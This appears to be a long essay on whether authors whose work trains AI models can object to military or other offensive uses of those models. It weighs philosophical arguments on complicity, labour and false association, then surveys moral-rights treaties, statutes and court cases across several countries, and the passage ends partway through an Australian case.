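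Complicity matters more for a novelist's next story. A novelist who posts it knowing that a developer will train on it, and that an army will use the resulting model, comes much closer to meeting Lepora and Goodin's conditions for complicity. If the only way to refuse is to stop publishing, novelists must give up a great deal to keep a clear conscience. This is a good reason to tell contributors what models do and to let them keep new work out, but a weaker reason to let them control models that already exist.

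### Contributions too small to notice

Even a fully informed contributor may be told that one story among millions cannot matter. The best-known reply to this kind of excuse is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim wired to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but ends up in agony. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

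Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. One might object that a thousand harmless button presses can't add up to agony, so some of the torturers' presses must do harm that the victim fails to notice. But then the torturers are harming people, so on either view they can't excuse themselves by saying that each press is harmless.

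This argument shows that a contribution isn't excused by being small, but it gives the novelist limited help. Unlike Parfit's torturers, who know what their buttons do, the novelist did not know what posting the story would do. The argument also concerns what contributors to a harm must not do, whereas the novelist wants a right against other people. Even people who know what they are contributing to may not count as joining in. Katz, writing about consumers who buy from companies that do wrong, doubts that making a purchase is a way of joining a group action, and posting a story on a personal website looks even less like one.

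Parfit's reasoning works much better against developers. A bank programmer who skims a fraction of a cent from each of ten million accounts can't plead that each theft was trivial, even if no customer notices. Likewise, if training on a work without permission wrongs its author at all, a developer that does it on a vast scale can't defend itself by saying that each taking was trivial. Goetze reports that LAION-5B, a commonly used image dataset, has nearly 5 billion captioned pictures.

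The bank customers would want their money back and the programmer stopped, and it would make sense for them to pursue both as a group. But none of them would gain a right to decide how the programmer spends the money.

### Labour and exploitation

Goetze's central argument is that developers who scrape artists' work take their labour. Scraping is not a heist, since no artist loses the original, and it is not mainly plagiarism, since image generators seldom reproduce a training picture. The argument adapts John Locke, who held that people own themselves and so own their labour, and that they come to own what they mix it with. Artists mix their labour with materials that nobody owns, such as language and stories, so they own the result. A developer who trains on it is like a thief who bakes a cake with a farmer's stolen grain and has no right to the cake, despite having worked to make it.

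Artists learn from other artists all the time, so if learning from someone's pictures without permission is theft, much of art is theft. Goetze answers this objection partly with the norms of sharing described above and partly with an argument about fairness. A human artist draws on a few works at a time and produces new ones slowly, whereas an image generator draws on its whole training set and can flood the market. The gains go to large companies and the losses to people who were already badly paid. Goetze doesn't think royalties would solve this, because image generators would still crowd artists out.

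Critics reply that weavers had the same complaint about the power loom. Displacement may call for help from the state, but it doesn't depend on whose work the developer used. Illustrators lose commissions whether or not their drawings are in the dataset.

Others have looked for a right that would restrict training without restricting human learners. James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), which Bozenhard summarises, considers giving creators a right as broad as a patent. When a person learns from a work, freedom of thought would usually outweigh this right, but a model has no such freedom. McIntyre doubts that authors have so broad a right, however, and prefers to compare a website to a gallery, whose owner can ban cameras and still admit visitors. Bozenhard objects that this gives the power to the gallery and leaves the artist dependent on it.

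Bozenhard proposes instead that the difference is responsibility. We can praise or blame a painter for how they use someone else's work, and ask for their reasons, but we cannot do this with a model. However, people run the company that trained the model, and we can ask them. Bozenhard answers that responsibility might then spread across too many people, which is not very convincing, since courts deal with companies every day. Bozenhard also leaves open what kind of property right would follow. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* more directly proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training.

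Even if some version of the labour argument succeeds, it may not give the novelist a say over what the army does with the model. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Goetze sets aside Nozick's general doubts about mixing labour with things, but this example closely matches the contributor's position. The novelist may own the whole story without owning any part of a model built from millions of texts.

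The labour argument also applies equally to military and civilian uses. If a model was built on stolen work, the work is just as stolen when a hospital uses the model as when an army does. Exploited workers can demand pay, and perhaps an end to the exploitation, but it is much less clear that they can choose the customers.

### False association

Sarah Andersen draws a popular webcomic in a simple black-and-white style. Goetze describes how far-right trolls edited her strips to carry racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that the altered comics were not hers. She then learned that image generators could imitate aspects of her style, which would make this kind of forgery far easier. She has a strong claim to a say over such uses, because readers may form false beliefs about what she thinks.

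But the claim is mainly against whoever passes the fakes off as hers, and perhaps against a developer that makes doing so easy. It also depends on output that people can see. Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, notes that a generative model's output is largely unclear until somebody uses the model. She concludes that an author who wants control over training for personal reasons would have to show both harmful output and what was in the training set. The novelist can show neither. A list of coordinates does not resemble anyone's short story, and no one will take it for the novelist's opinion.

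### The teacher, the taxpayer and the scientist

The Prindle essay raises an objection to its own view. If a philosophy teacher writes a guide to essay-writing that shapes everything the students write afterwards, it would be absurd for the teacher to own a share of their work. It would be equally absurd for a mathematics teacher to forbid a former pupil to design missiles. The developer's critics can reply that the teacher agreed to teach, and that the pupil is a person whose freedom matters. But the first point repeats the consent argument, the second only removes an objection to a veto, and neither explains why the novelist should have one.

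Pacifist taxpayers are closer to the novelist's position. They contribute a tiny amount, against their will, to a common pool that pays for weapons, though unlike the novelist they know it. Courts have generally not let them withhold the money. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), an Amish employer objected on religious grounds to paying social security tax. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that the tax system could not function if people could opt out of spending that offended their beliefs, and gave objections to war as an example.

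Taxpayers can't individually veto how their money is spent, but in return they can vote and read the budget, and a legislature with some claim to represent them decides what to buy. AI contributors get none of this from a developer, which is a private company with no authority to tax anyone. The comparison therefore counts against individual vetoes and in favour of some collective say.

Scientists give up control of their work when they publish it, much as authors do. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, refusing to send a copy of a wartime paper to a researcher at an aircraft company who wanted it for work on guided missiles. Wiener admitted that the researcher could get the paper with enough effort, so his refusal was only a symbolic protest. He claimed no right to stop anyone from using the results, but he could still withhold his future help,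 and he said he would be careful about what he published from then on.

Wiener's position seems reasonable to many people partly because nobody can own a fact. A short story is not a fact, but an army's model uses regularities of language to which the story contributed, rather than the story itself. Those regularities look more like Wiener's results than like the novelist's prose.

### When vetoes collide

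Suppose a veto over use survived all this, and every contributor had one. The novelist vetoes military use. A poet whose city is being bombed believes the real wrong is refusing to help its defenders, and objects to any model that armies can't use.

The novelist asks the developer not to serve armies and the poet asks it to serve them, but the poet can also phrase this as a prohibition on using the poems in a model that is closed to armies. Opening the model to armies would then override the novelist, and closing it to them would override the poet. The developer could respect both only by running no model at all, which would deny every other contributor the uses they welcomed.

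This problem grows with the number of contributors. Suppose each of ten million contributors has a one-in-a-million chance of vetoing a given use, independently of the others. The chance that nobody vetoes it is 0.999999 to the power of ten million, or about 1 in 22,000. Real objections are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but one objector is always enough to block a use. In 1998, the law professor Michael Heller called this pattern the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can each block its use.

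If contributors control only their own work, their claims need not conflict. A developer could train a separate model for each contested use, drawing only on works whose authors accept that use. The novelist's story would stay out of the army's model, and the poet's poems would stay out of the model that is closed to armies. This would be expensive, and it would do nothing about models that already exist. The army would also still have a model built from other people's stories, so the arrangement might satisfy a novelist who wanted no part in the killing, but not one who wanted to prevent it.

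### Trusts, votes and the right to leave

Jenkins thinks the claim should belong to creative communities. Artists' data is valuable to developers in aggregate, she argues, and this should not give each artist a separate claim. She proposes a right to payment inspired by data trusteeships, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of a group. Unlike a single contributor, such a trustee could demand to know what a model is for and withhold a hundred thousand works at once, enough that a developer might notice. It would have little leverage wherever the law lets developers train without a licence.

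Jenkins's proposal concerns money, and it also aims to protect artists who use AI in their own work. To give contributors a say over uses, the trust would have to write use restrictions into its licences, and its members would have to agree on them. A majority vote is the natural method, but it is unclear how many votes each member should get. One vote per person would give a novelist the same weight as somebody who once wrote a product review, while one vote per work would give control to the most prolific members.

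Before the vote, the novelist contributed unknowingly and was not to blame. Once outvoted, the novelist knows that the trust licenses work to the army, and a member who could leave but chooses to stay comes close to meeting Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity. A voting scheme without a right to leave would therefore impose on dissenters what they were complaining about.

A right to leave fixes this but weakens the trust somewhat, because the members who care most about a restriction are the most likely to leave when they lose the vote, and those who stay will care less about winning it next time. The right also has to cover future training to be worth much, since leaving the trust doesn't remove a story from existing weights. Still, combining a vote with a right to leave treats the novelist and the poet better than any of the alternatives, because both can argue for their view and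 neither can impose it on the other or be forced to take part.

### Can a developer claim what it denies to contributors?

A developer that refuses to let an army use its model might explain that it built the model and doesn't want it used to kill. Contributors can reply that they helped build it too. If helping to make something gives people a say over its use, contributors should have one, and if it doesn't, the developer needs another basis for its own say.

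The developer could reply that its share is far larger, since it designed the model, assembled the data and paid for the computing. That is true compared with any one contributor, but much less obvious compared with all of them together, because they produced nearly everything the model learned from.

A better reply is that the developer is declining to do a job, not claiming a right as a maker. A print shop can turn down the army's recruiting poster without owning any rights in the design, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise refuse a customer. The developer also has a stronger reason to refuse than the novelist does, because it would be contributing a great deal, voluntarily and with full knowledge of the purpose.

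Contributors can accept all of this and make the same argument for themselves. If the developer is free to withhold its work from the army, the novelist should be free to withhold a story from the developer. The developer could refuse because the army had to ask, but it never asked the novelist. If it values its own chance to refuse, it has trouble explaining why contributors didn't need one.

The developer's remaining defence is that training is more like reading than like taking delivery of goods, and that authors who publish cannot choose their readers. The developer can consistently say this and still refuse some uses of its model, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers and is only refusing to provide a service. But a developer that publishes its weights has released its work much as a novelist does by publishing a book. If it then claims a right, simply as the model's maker,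 to stop an army from using those weights, it claims a kind of control that it denied to the people whose work it trained on.

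## What treaties and statutes let authors object to

Several legislatures have given authors more control over offensive uses than the arguments about authorship would support. How much more depends mainly on whether a statute's wording lets authors object only when somebody alters the work, or also when an unaltered work appears in an offensive setting. The recruiting poster reproduces the novelist's paragraph word for word, so the novelist could object to it only under the second kind of statute.

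### The Berne Convention

Article 6bis, the Convention's provision on moral rights, dates from a 1928 conference in Rome. Brown-Pedersen (2018), in *The Inadequacy of UK Moral Rights Protection*, a student article comparing several countries, notes that delegates considered four rights: attribution, integrity, disclosure and withdrawal. The conference dropped disclosure and withdrawal after common-law countries objected. It also tied the integrity right to the author's "honor or reputation", partly so that common-law countries could protect the right through existing laws such as defamation, according to a WIPO guide to the copyright treaties.

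The 1928 text covered "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work. The novelist could not object to the poster under that text, because the army did not modify the work. In 1948 a conference in Brussels added the words "or other derogatory action in relation to", and lawyers still disagree about whether they cover using an unmodified work in a new context.

The best argument that "derogatory action" covers uses that leave the work unchanged is that the phrase, which the delegates added in Brussels, would otherwise be redundant, since "other modification" already covers changes to the work. An older WIPO guide explains that the addition emphasises that an author's reputation can suffer without any distortion or modification. The later WIPO guide adds that the right protects the author's honour as a human being as well as a writer, and gives "a politically charged context"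 as an example of what may harm it. A glossary entry on *derogatory action* also takes the phrase to mean something other than a change to the work.

The later guide relies on a passage from the conference's official report that doesn't quite support it. In *General Report on the Work of the Brussels Diplomatic Conference*, Plaisant (1948) wrote that authors need protection in the role they play "on the literary stage" and not only as writers. This sounds broad, but he then defined a derogatory action as one liable to "harm the person through distortion of his work". If distortion means changing the words, the poster falls outside the definition.

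The French version of Article 6bis, which prevails if it conflicts with the English, also supports the narrow reading. It covers "toute autre atteinte à la même œuvre", roughly any other attack on the same work, and it is hard to see how reproducing a paragraph perfectly on a poster is an attack on it. The English wording has varied. An old U.S. Copyright Office study gives the 1948 addition as "any other action in relation to the said work", without the word "derogatory".

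The broad reading still seems better, because the redundancy argument is hard to answer and a person can distort what a passage means without changing its words. But authors can't safely rely on it. On either reading, the use must also harm the author's honour or reputation, which is a problem for the novelist in the codebook case, because nobody outside the army knows about the use.

The dispute matters less than one might expect, because under Article 5 of the WIPO text of Berne, the extent of protection depends on the law of the country where the author claims it. A French novelist who objects to a poster in Ohio therefore has to rely on American law. A government that thinks another country has breached the Convention can in principle take it to the International Court of Justice, but none has done so over moral rights. Trade disputes don't help either, because the World Trade Organization's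 agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, incorporates most of Berne but not its moral rights provision. Bambauer and Woods report that American negotiators insisted on leaving it out.

### Britain and Canada

Britain joined the Convention at the start but had no statutory integrity right until the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. Section 80 gives authors the right to object to "derogatory treatment" of their work, and defines treatment as "any addition to, deletion from or alteration to or adaptation of the work". Parliament left out the words that delegates had added to the Convention in Brussels forty years earlier. A use that doesn't change the work isn't a treatment, so a court doesn't consider whether it is derogatory.

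The novelist could argue that printing one paragraph deletes the rest of the book, but this would turn every quotation into a treatment, which Parliament can hardly have intended. Even if this argument succeeded, section 80 applies to novels mainly when someone publishes a derogatory treatment commercially, performs it in public or communicates it to the public, and an army that pastes up free posters arguably does none of these. Brown-Pedersen thinks the narrow definition of treatment puts Britain in breach of Berne, but that is true only if the broad reading of Article 6bis is correct.

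Canada's legislators dealt with the problem directly. Under section 28.2 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (2012), anyone infringes the integrity right who, to the prejudice of the author's honour or reputation, does either of two things:

1. distorts, mutilates or otherwise modifies the work; or
2. uses the work "in association with a product, service, cause or institution".

An army is an institution and a war is plausibly a cause, so the poster fits the second branch even if nobody changed a word. The novelist would still have to prove harm to honour or reputation. An archived Government of Canada page overstates the right by leaving out that condition and saying creators can stop anyone from using their work in such an association.

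Brown-Pedersen reaches the opposite conclusion and groups Canada with Britain as a country that doesn't protect authors against changes of context. The argument relies on section 28.2(3), which says that moving a work, or changing the physical means of displaying it, is not by itself a distortion, mutilation or modification. But that exemption limits only the first branch. Moving a painting to a different room doesn't by itself modify it, but a gallery may still infringe by hanging it at a rally for a cause that damages the painter's honour.

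Canada's wording also comes closest to covering the codebook. The Swedish and British provisions apply when the work reaches the public in some way, but section 28.2 has no such requirement. On a literal reading, the army is using the novel in association with an institution. But while the use stays secret, it does no obvious harm to the novelist's reputation.

According to *Moral Rights in Canadian Copyright Law*, Berne does not require this right of association. If so, Canada has gone beyond its treaty obligations, and other countries could do the same.

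### France, Germany and Sweden

Article L121-1 of the French code gives authors a right to respect for their name, authorship and work. It doesn't mention alteration or setting, or require harm to honour or reputation. A French novelist can therefore object to the cut ending without proving that anyone thinks less of them. An objection to the poster is less certain, because it depends on whether respect for a work includes respect for where it appears. The wording doesn't rule that out.

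German law requires more weighing of interests. Section 14 of the Copyright Act lets authors forbid any distortion or other impairment of their work that could endanger their legitimate intellectual or personal interests in it. As with the French version of Berne, a judge has to decide whether an unaltered paragraph on a recruiting poster is impaired. Because the author's interests must be "legitimate," the judge may also weigh them against other people's. Those who worked on a film can object only to gross distortions.

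Sweden's wording is much less ambiguous. Section 3 of its Copyright Act forbids changing a work in a way that violates the author's literary or artistic reputation or individuality, and separately forbids making it available to the public in a form or context that does so. The second rule covers the poster if the novelist can show the required harm. Because the law protects individuality as well as reputation, Brown-Pedersen observes, even an improvement can infringe the Nordic right, since a better ending may not reflect the author's individuality.

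The Swedish provision doesn't reach the codebook, because the army makes nothing available to the public.

### Australia, Japan and India

Australia's moral rights law, enacted in 2000, adopted the broad reading of Berne. *Prejudice to Honour or Reputation*, an article on the Australian provisions, explains that derogatory treatment includes "the doing of anything else in relation to the work" if the result prejudices the author's honour or reputation. For artworks, the Act specifically covers a public exhibition that causes such prejudice because of how or where it is held.

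The Act also contains a defence that reduces the effect of this breadth on users. A person who subjected the work to derogatory treatment doesn't infringe if the treatment was reasonable in all the circumstances. The court has to consider, among other things, the nature of the work, the purpose, manner and context of the use, and industry practice. The novelist might prove real harm and still lose, because the Australian army could argue that recruiting soldiers is a lawful public purpose and that quoting novels is an ordinary way to write a poster.

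Japanese law has different tests for altering a work and using it. Article 20 of the Copyright Act lets authors object, with some exceptions, to modifications made against their will, whether or not the changes harm anyone's honour. Article 113 treats exploiting a work in a way that harms the author's honour or reputation as an infringement of moral rights. That rule doesn't require any change to the work, so it could cover the poster. It is less likely to cover the codebook, because "exploitation" in Japanese copyright law generally refers to acts such as copying a work or presenting it to the public, rather than simply using a copy.

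India's section 57 follows the 1948 text of Berne closely. Authors can restrain, or claim damages for, any distortion, mutilation, modification "or other act in relation to the said work" that would prejudice their honour or reputation. The section has no reasonableness defence. Under an explanation in the section, failing to display a work, or to display it to the author's satisfaction, isn't an infringement, which gives galleries some protection.

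### The United States

American law gives novelists no integrity right. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA) covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs made for exhibition, and only if they exist in a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of at most 200. It excludes books and posters. Artists who qualify can stop intentional distortion or modification that would harm their honour or reputation, and can prevent the destruction of a work "of recognized stature". They have very little say over how their work is displayed, because a modification that results from public presentation, including lighting and placement, doesn't count unless gross negligence caused it.

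Bambauer and Woods predict that the bills on AI imitation will fail. Their main reason is that Congress and the courts have repeatedly removed the few protections that existed. Their main examples concern films. In 1988 Congress required distributors who materially altered certain classic films, for instance by colouring them, to attach a label stating that the original makers had no part in the alteration. It repealed the requirement four years later. In *Dastar* (2003), the Supreme Court held that trademark law did not require a company selling edited footage from an old television series to credit the studio that made it. In 2005, while directors were suing a firm for selling edited copies of films, Congress protected companies that help households skip objectionable scenes.

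When an employee creates something as part of their job, American law treats the employer as its author, so the employee can't claim an author's moral rights in it. In Britain the employer usually owns the copyright, but the employee remains the author.

This is good evidence of a habit, though the record is a little more mixed than the essay's title suggests. Congress did pass VARA and the film-labelling law, but it made the first very narrow and soon repealed the second. And 38 states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control uses of their name, image or likeness. One of the pending bills, the NO FAKES Act, would protect a person's voice and visual likeness against digital replicas, so it resembles that state right more than a French moral right. Hostility to moral rights may therefore be a weaker obstacle to the bill than Bambauer and Woods expect. The bill wouldn't help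 the novelist, though, because an army's use of a story doesn't replicate anyone's voice or face.

They advise reformers to base their arguments on financial harm rather than on the author's personality, and to rely on trademark law. A pacifist novelist who has lost no sales can't argue financial harm. Trademark law might help with the poster, because federal law forbids some false claims of affiliation and readers might think the novelist had joined the campaign.

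American authors who keep their copyright can sometimes use it as a substitute for an integrity right. When a Texas church staged *Hamilton* without a licence and added Christian themes and anti-LGBTQ comments, Lin-Manuel Miranda used his right over adaptations to win damages and a written apology. But when the federal government uses a work without permission, the copyright owner can sue only for compensation under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, so the novelist couldn't make the US Army take the poster down.

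### Waiver and duration

A right against offensive uses does little for authors if every publishing contract removes it. Berne provides that moral rights survive the transfer of the economic rights, and Brown-Pedersen infers that authors shouldn't be able to waive them, or at least not freely. The history suggests otherwise, since France asked the 1948 conference to make the rights inalienable and, as Plaisant records, failed to get that wording. Article 6bis also prevents authors only from losing their moral rights by selling the copyright, not from agreeing to give them up.

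Britain allows almost any waiver of moral rights. Under section 87, an author can give them up in a signed document covering one work or all works, including works not yet written. Canadian authors can waive their rights without writing anything down. Brown-Pedersen quotes the copyright scholar David Vaver's complaint that such rights may have achieved only "the insertion of an extra paragraph in the transfer and sale agreement". Waivers seriously weaken Canada's provision on causes and institutions, because the authors with the least bargaining power are the most likely to agree to them.

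Swedish authors can waive the right only for a use that is limited in nature and extent, so a clause covering every future use would not bind them. Outside employment, Australia generally requires written consent that specifies the acts and the works. Under either rule, a publisher would have to specify use by the army, or something like it, before the novelist signed.

How long moral rights last affects who can object after the author dies. Since 1967, Berne has required countries to protect moral rights at least until the economic rights expire, but it allows some countries to let some of these rights end when the author dies. According to the older WIPO guide, they can't all end then. For most works made since June 1991, VARA's rights end when the artist dies, which is hard to reconcile with that reading unless other American laws fill the gap.

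| Law | Must someone alter the work? | Is an offensive context enough? | Who judges the harm? | Can the author waive? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berne, Article 6bis | Disputed | Disputed | Left to national courts | No explicit rule | At least as long as economic rights, with exceptions |
| France | Not stated | Possibly | No honour test in the text | No, the right is inalienable | Perpetual |
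| Germany | "Impairment" needed | Possibly | Court assesses legitimate interests | Can agree to particular changes; no general waiver in the Act | 70 years after death |
| Sweden | No | Yes, if public | Others, with some weight for the author's view | Only for limited uses | 70 years after death |
| UK | Yes | No | Others | Yes, very broadly | As long as copyright |
| Canada | No | Yes, for a product, service, cause or institution | Author and others | Yes, even orally | As long as copyright |
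| Australia | No | Yes, unless reasonable | Not stated | Written consent, usually to specified acts | As long as copyright; for films, the author's life |
| Japan | No | Yes | Author's will for changes; not stated for uses | Not transferable; no rule on waiver | No fixed end to protection after death |
| India | No | Yes | Not stated | No explicit rule | No fixed end |
| US (VARA) | Yes | Almost never | Not stated | Signed document naming the work and uses | Usually the artist's life |

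### Whose sense of honour counts

Statutes contain the least detail on who judges the harm. The British and Canadian Acts both use the words "honour or reputation", but courts apply them differently. Brown-Pedersen reports that British judges ask whether a reasonable outsider would see harm, while Canadian judges also consider how the author sees it. In the Nordic countries the test is formally objective, yet Swedish courts have given some weight to the author's own reaction.

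The pacifist novelist's claim depends heavily on whether honour means only other people's regard for the author or also includes the author's own sense of integrity. A secret codebook can't affect what other people think, but it could gravely insult a committed pacifist who later finds out. Under Canada's wording, the claim might depend entirely on how much a judge cared about the insult. Judges in France and Germany must first decide whether the right covers an unaltered work in an ugly setting at all. A statute can let an author bring a claim, as Canada's does for the poster, but only rulings show how often such claims succeed.

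## How courts have ruled when authors objected to an offensive use

Few authors have asked a court to stop a use that did not alter their work. In the best-known attempt, courts in New York and Paris ruled in opposite ways on the same film.

### Soviet music in an anti-Soviet film

In 1948 Twentieth Century-Fox released *The Iron Curtain*, a spy film about a Soviet defector in Canada. It used music by four Soviet composers, Dmitri Shostakovich, Sergei Prokofiev, Aram Khachaturian and Nikolai Myaskovsky, for about 45 of its 87 minutes. The opening credits named all four. Fox didn't need their permission in the United States, because the country had no copyright agreement with the Soviet Union and the music was in the public domain there.

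The composers still sued, and they lost in *Shostakovich v. Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corp* (1948), decided by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. They relied on privacy, defamation, deliberate injury and moral rights, and Justice Koch rejected all four. He held that the credits did not invade the composers' privacy, because anyone who publishes a public-domain work may name its author. The film did not defame them either, since audiences have no reason to think a composer approves of a use that everybody is free to make. He contrasted this with copyrighted work, where the public expects that the author agreed, probably for a fee.

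Koch was willing to assume that a court could enforce moral rights, but he could not find a standard for doing so. He asked whether it should be "good taste, artistic worth, political beliefs, moral concepts" or something else. He also held that the public's freedom to use public-domain music outweighed any such right. An appeal court affirmed the decision in 1949.

Commentators disagreed about the ruling. Sidney Post Simpson and Bernard Schwartz thought the composers had a valid complaint and faulted the court for failing to work out a standard. William Strauss replied in 1955 that composers shouldn't be able to censor uses of their music for political reasons. Koch's reasoning is less discouraging for the pacifist novelist than the result suggests. The novelist's paragraph is still in copyright, so by that reasoning people who see it on an army poster would probably assume that the novelist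 had agreed.

The Soviet government then transferred rights in the music to Le Chant du Monde, a French publisher with ties to the French Communist Party, so that the publisher could sue in France. On 13 January 1953 the Paris court of appeal ruled for the publisher, banned distribution of the film in France and awarded damages.

This ruling is weaker evidence that an author can stop a hostile use of an unaltered work than writers on moral rights often claim, because the dispute also depended on whether Soviet copyright had any effect in France. *Société Fox Europa and American Twentieth Century Fox* (1970), a published case report, lists a later ruling between the same parties, from December 1959, under that question. If the publisher owned an enforceable French copyright, Fox had used the music without a licence, and the publisher could have won regardless of the film's politics.

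It is also unclear whether the objection the courts heard was the composers' or the Soviet government's. The historian Kiril Tomoff traced the paperwork through the Soviet bureaucracy and concluded that the government had directed the New York suit. The composers probably also feared what would happen to them if the authorities linked them with the film. No judge could have found out whether they sincerely hated it.

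### Pop songs at far-right rallies

The German cases are better evidence, because nobody disputes that the musicians themselves objected, and the user had paid for the music. During the 2014 state election in Thuringia, the far-right NPD held rallies in market squares. After its state chairman spoke, the party played pop songs over loudspeakers while he talked to people in the crowd. The songs included Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and two by the band Die Höhner.

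Fischer had not written her song, so she could not claim an author's right. She relied on the equivalent right for performers, which lets them forbid others from impairing a performance in ways that could damage their reputation. The regional court in Erfurt refused her an interim order, reasoning that a neutral listener wouldn't infer that she sympathised with the party. In March 2015 the higher regional court in Thuringia reversed this. Simokat and Köhler (2016) report in *Musik auf Wahlkampfveranstaltungen* that the judges found the song had accompanied the chairman's appearance and had not merely filled a pause, so people might think Fischer was going along with the campaign.

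Simokat and Köhler think the court got the result wrong, but they accept its view that playing an unaltered song can impair it. Fischer had recorded light entertainment, and the party falsified the performance's purpose by using it for politics. Simokat and Köhler would not say the same of a party that played a song just for fun, as the conservative CDU did with a song by the punk band Die Toten Hosen while celebrating its 2013 election win.

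The court then had to weigh Fischer's interests against the party's freedoms, and it gave the party little to put on its side. Freedom of expression did not apply, because playing somebody else's unpolitical song conveys a mood and doesn't state an opinion. That left only the general freedom to act as one likes, which is much easier to outweigh. Simokat and Köhler agree with this too, but think the judges exaggerated the harm to Fischer. They argue that:

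- music matters in modern campaigns, and small parties can't easily persuade artists to perform live;
- a party keeps its constitutional privileges until the Constitutional Court bans it, however extreme it is;
- Fischer could demand a right of reply if the media reported on the rallies;
- sensible people would not infer sympathy from a song, since organisers pay a fee to GEMA, the German music collecting society, and don't have to ask each artist.

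The last of these arguments is the most persuasive. If everyone knows that a party doesn't need permission to play a song, they can't infer from its use that the singer supports the party. The argument about campaigns is weaker, because a party that loses one song still has thousands of others, and a right of reply in a newspaper would do little to correct the impression of someone who heard the song in the square.

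Die Höhner's case went further. The band wrote its own songs and so could claim the author's integrity right. It won in two courts, and the party asked the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, for permission to appeal again. The BGH's *Urheberrechtsverletzung durch eine politische Partei* (2017), whose title means "copyright infringement by a political party", rejected the request as inadmissible because no more than €20,000 was at stake. It then explained why the party would have lost anyway:

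1. The integrity right doesn't require a change to the work. It is enough that the way somebody presents or uses the work harms the author's interests in it.
2. The party had built the songs into the staging of its event, as a bridge from the speech to the conversations with voters.
3. The authors' interests outweighed the party's. The band had publicly opposed the party's aims, the Constitutional Court had classified the party as hostile to the constitution, and the party did not need these particular songs.
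4. Paying GEMA made no difference. Songwriters transfer to GEMA only the usual and foreseeable kinds of public performance, and election rallies are not among them.

The fourth point answers Simokat and Köhler's best argument, at least in law, since a party that has paid GEMA still needs something more. The third goes beyond false endorsement. The BGH reasoned that transferring the songs' mood to the campaign could harm the band, without asking whether anybody believed that Die Höhner supported the NPD. Ozzy Osbourne's objection to being sampled by Kanye West is closer to this kind of harm than to false endorsement, and a theory based only on reputation couldn't explain it.

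But the court left open whether musicians can refuse every political party, and its reasons relied on two unusual facts: the band had publicly opposed this party, and the party was hostile to the constitution. *Copyright case law of the German Bundesgerichtshof 2015* (Nordemann, 2021), a lawyer's review of the court's decisions, includes both facts in its summary of the case. A pacifist novelist who had spoken out against the army would share the band's public opposition, but could not argue that the army, a lawful part of the state, is hostile to the constitution. A court might well decide that authors have to accept the use of their work to recruit soldiers.

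Authors can also lose this weighing of interests when their work is destroyed. After a museum in Mannheim demolished a wing that contained an art installation, the BGH held in 2019 that destruction is the harshest impairment of a work, but that the owner's interests will usually outweigh the author's when the work is inseparable from a building.

### A comic-book cover with a racist message

In 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a politician from the Flemish far-right party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars whose cover imitated a comic-book cover by Willy Vandersteen. In the original, a benefactor scatters coins to a crowd. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent scatters them, and the people picking them up wear veils or have dark skin. Vandersteen's heirs and others with rights in the comics sued for copyright infringement, and Deckmyn replied that the drawing was a parody, which EU copyright law allows.

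In *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), the EU Court of Justice told a Belgian court that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. National courts must also fairly balance the rights holders' interests against the parodist's freedom of expression. If the disputed drawing conveyed a discriminatory message, the rights holders had, in principle, a legitimate interest in keeping their work from being associated with it. The EU court left the Belgian court to decide whether that applied here.

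The novelist needs exactly this interest in not being associated with a message, but the court applied it narrowly. The case concerned economic rights, since EU law doesn't harmonise moral rights, and the imitation was a new drawing. The court also tied the interest to discrimination on grounds of race, colour and ethnic origin, which EU law already prohibits, and did not hold that rights holders may object to any message they dislike.

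*Parody is not infringement* (2016), a post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that some critics thought even this went too far. They feared that judges would end up inspecting jokes for political correctness. The BGH addressed this concern in a 2016 case about an online contest to make celebrities look fat, in which a photographer sued a news website for showing an altered photograph of an actress. The court warned against using the balance of interests as a general check on political correctness, and sent the case back to the lower court. It also held that the photographer could have a legitimate interest in not being associated with an insult to the actress only if the editing was hidden. Viewers who can see that someone else changed the picture won't blame the photographer for it.

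### How judges decide whether an author's honour has suffered

In many countries the author must also prove harm to honour or reputation, and judges have differed on what evidence shows that harm. For Christmas 1981 the Eaton Centre, a Toronto shopping mall, tied red ribbons around the necks of the geese in Michael Snow's hanging sculpture *Flight Stop*. Snow said it was like hanging earrings on the Venus de Milo, and in 1982 an Ontario judge ordered the mall to remove the ribbons. The judge relied on the opinions of others in the art world but also gave weight to Snow's own, provided that Snow had reached it reasonably.

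Canadian courts later became stricter. In *Prise de parole v Guérin* (1995) a novelist complained that a textbook publisher had printed a cut version of his novel. The judge accepted that the publisher had substantially altered the book but rejected the integrity claim because the author had no objective evidence of harm to his honour or reputation.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Boomerang Investments Pty Ltd v Padgett (Liability)* (2020) discusses honour in unusual detail, although the authors lost. Harry Vanda and George Young wrote "Love Is in the Air" in 1977. The American duo Glass Candy copied part of the song, and the line became "France is in the air" for an Air France advertising campaign. The songwriters had long since assigned their copyright but kept their moral rights. Vanda and the estate of Young claimed that the change was derogatory.

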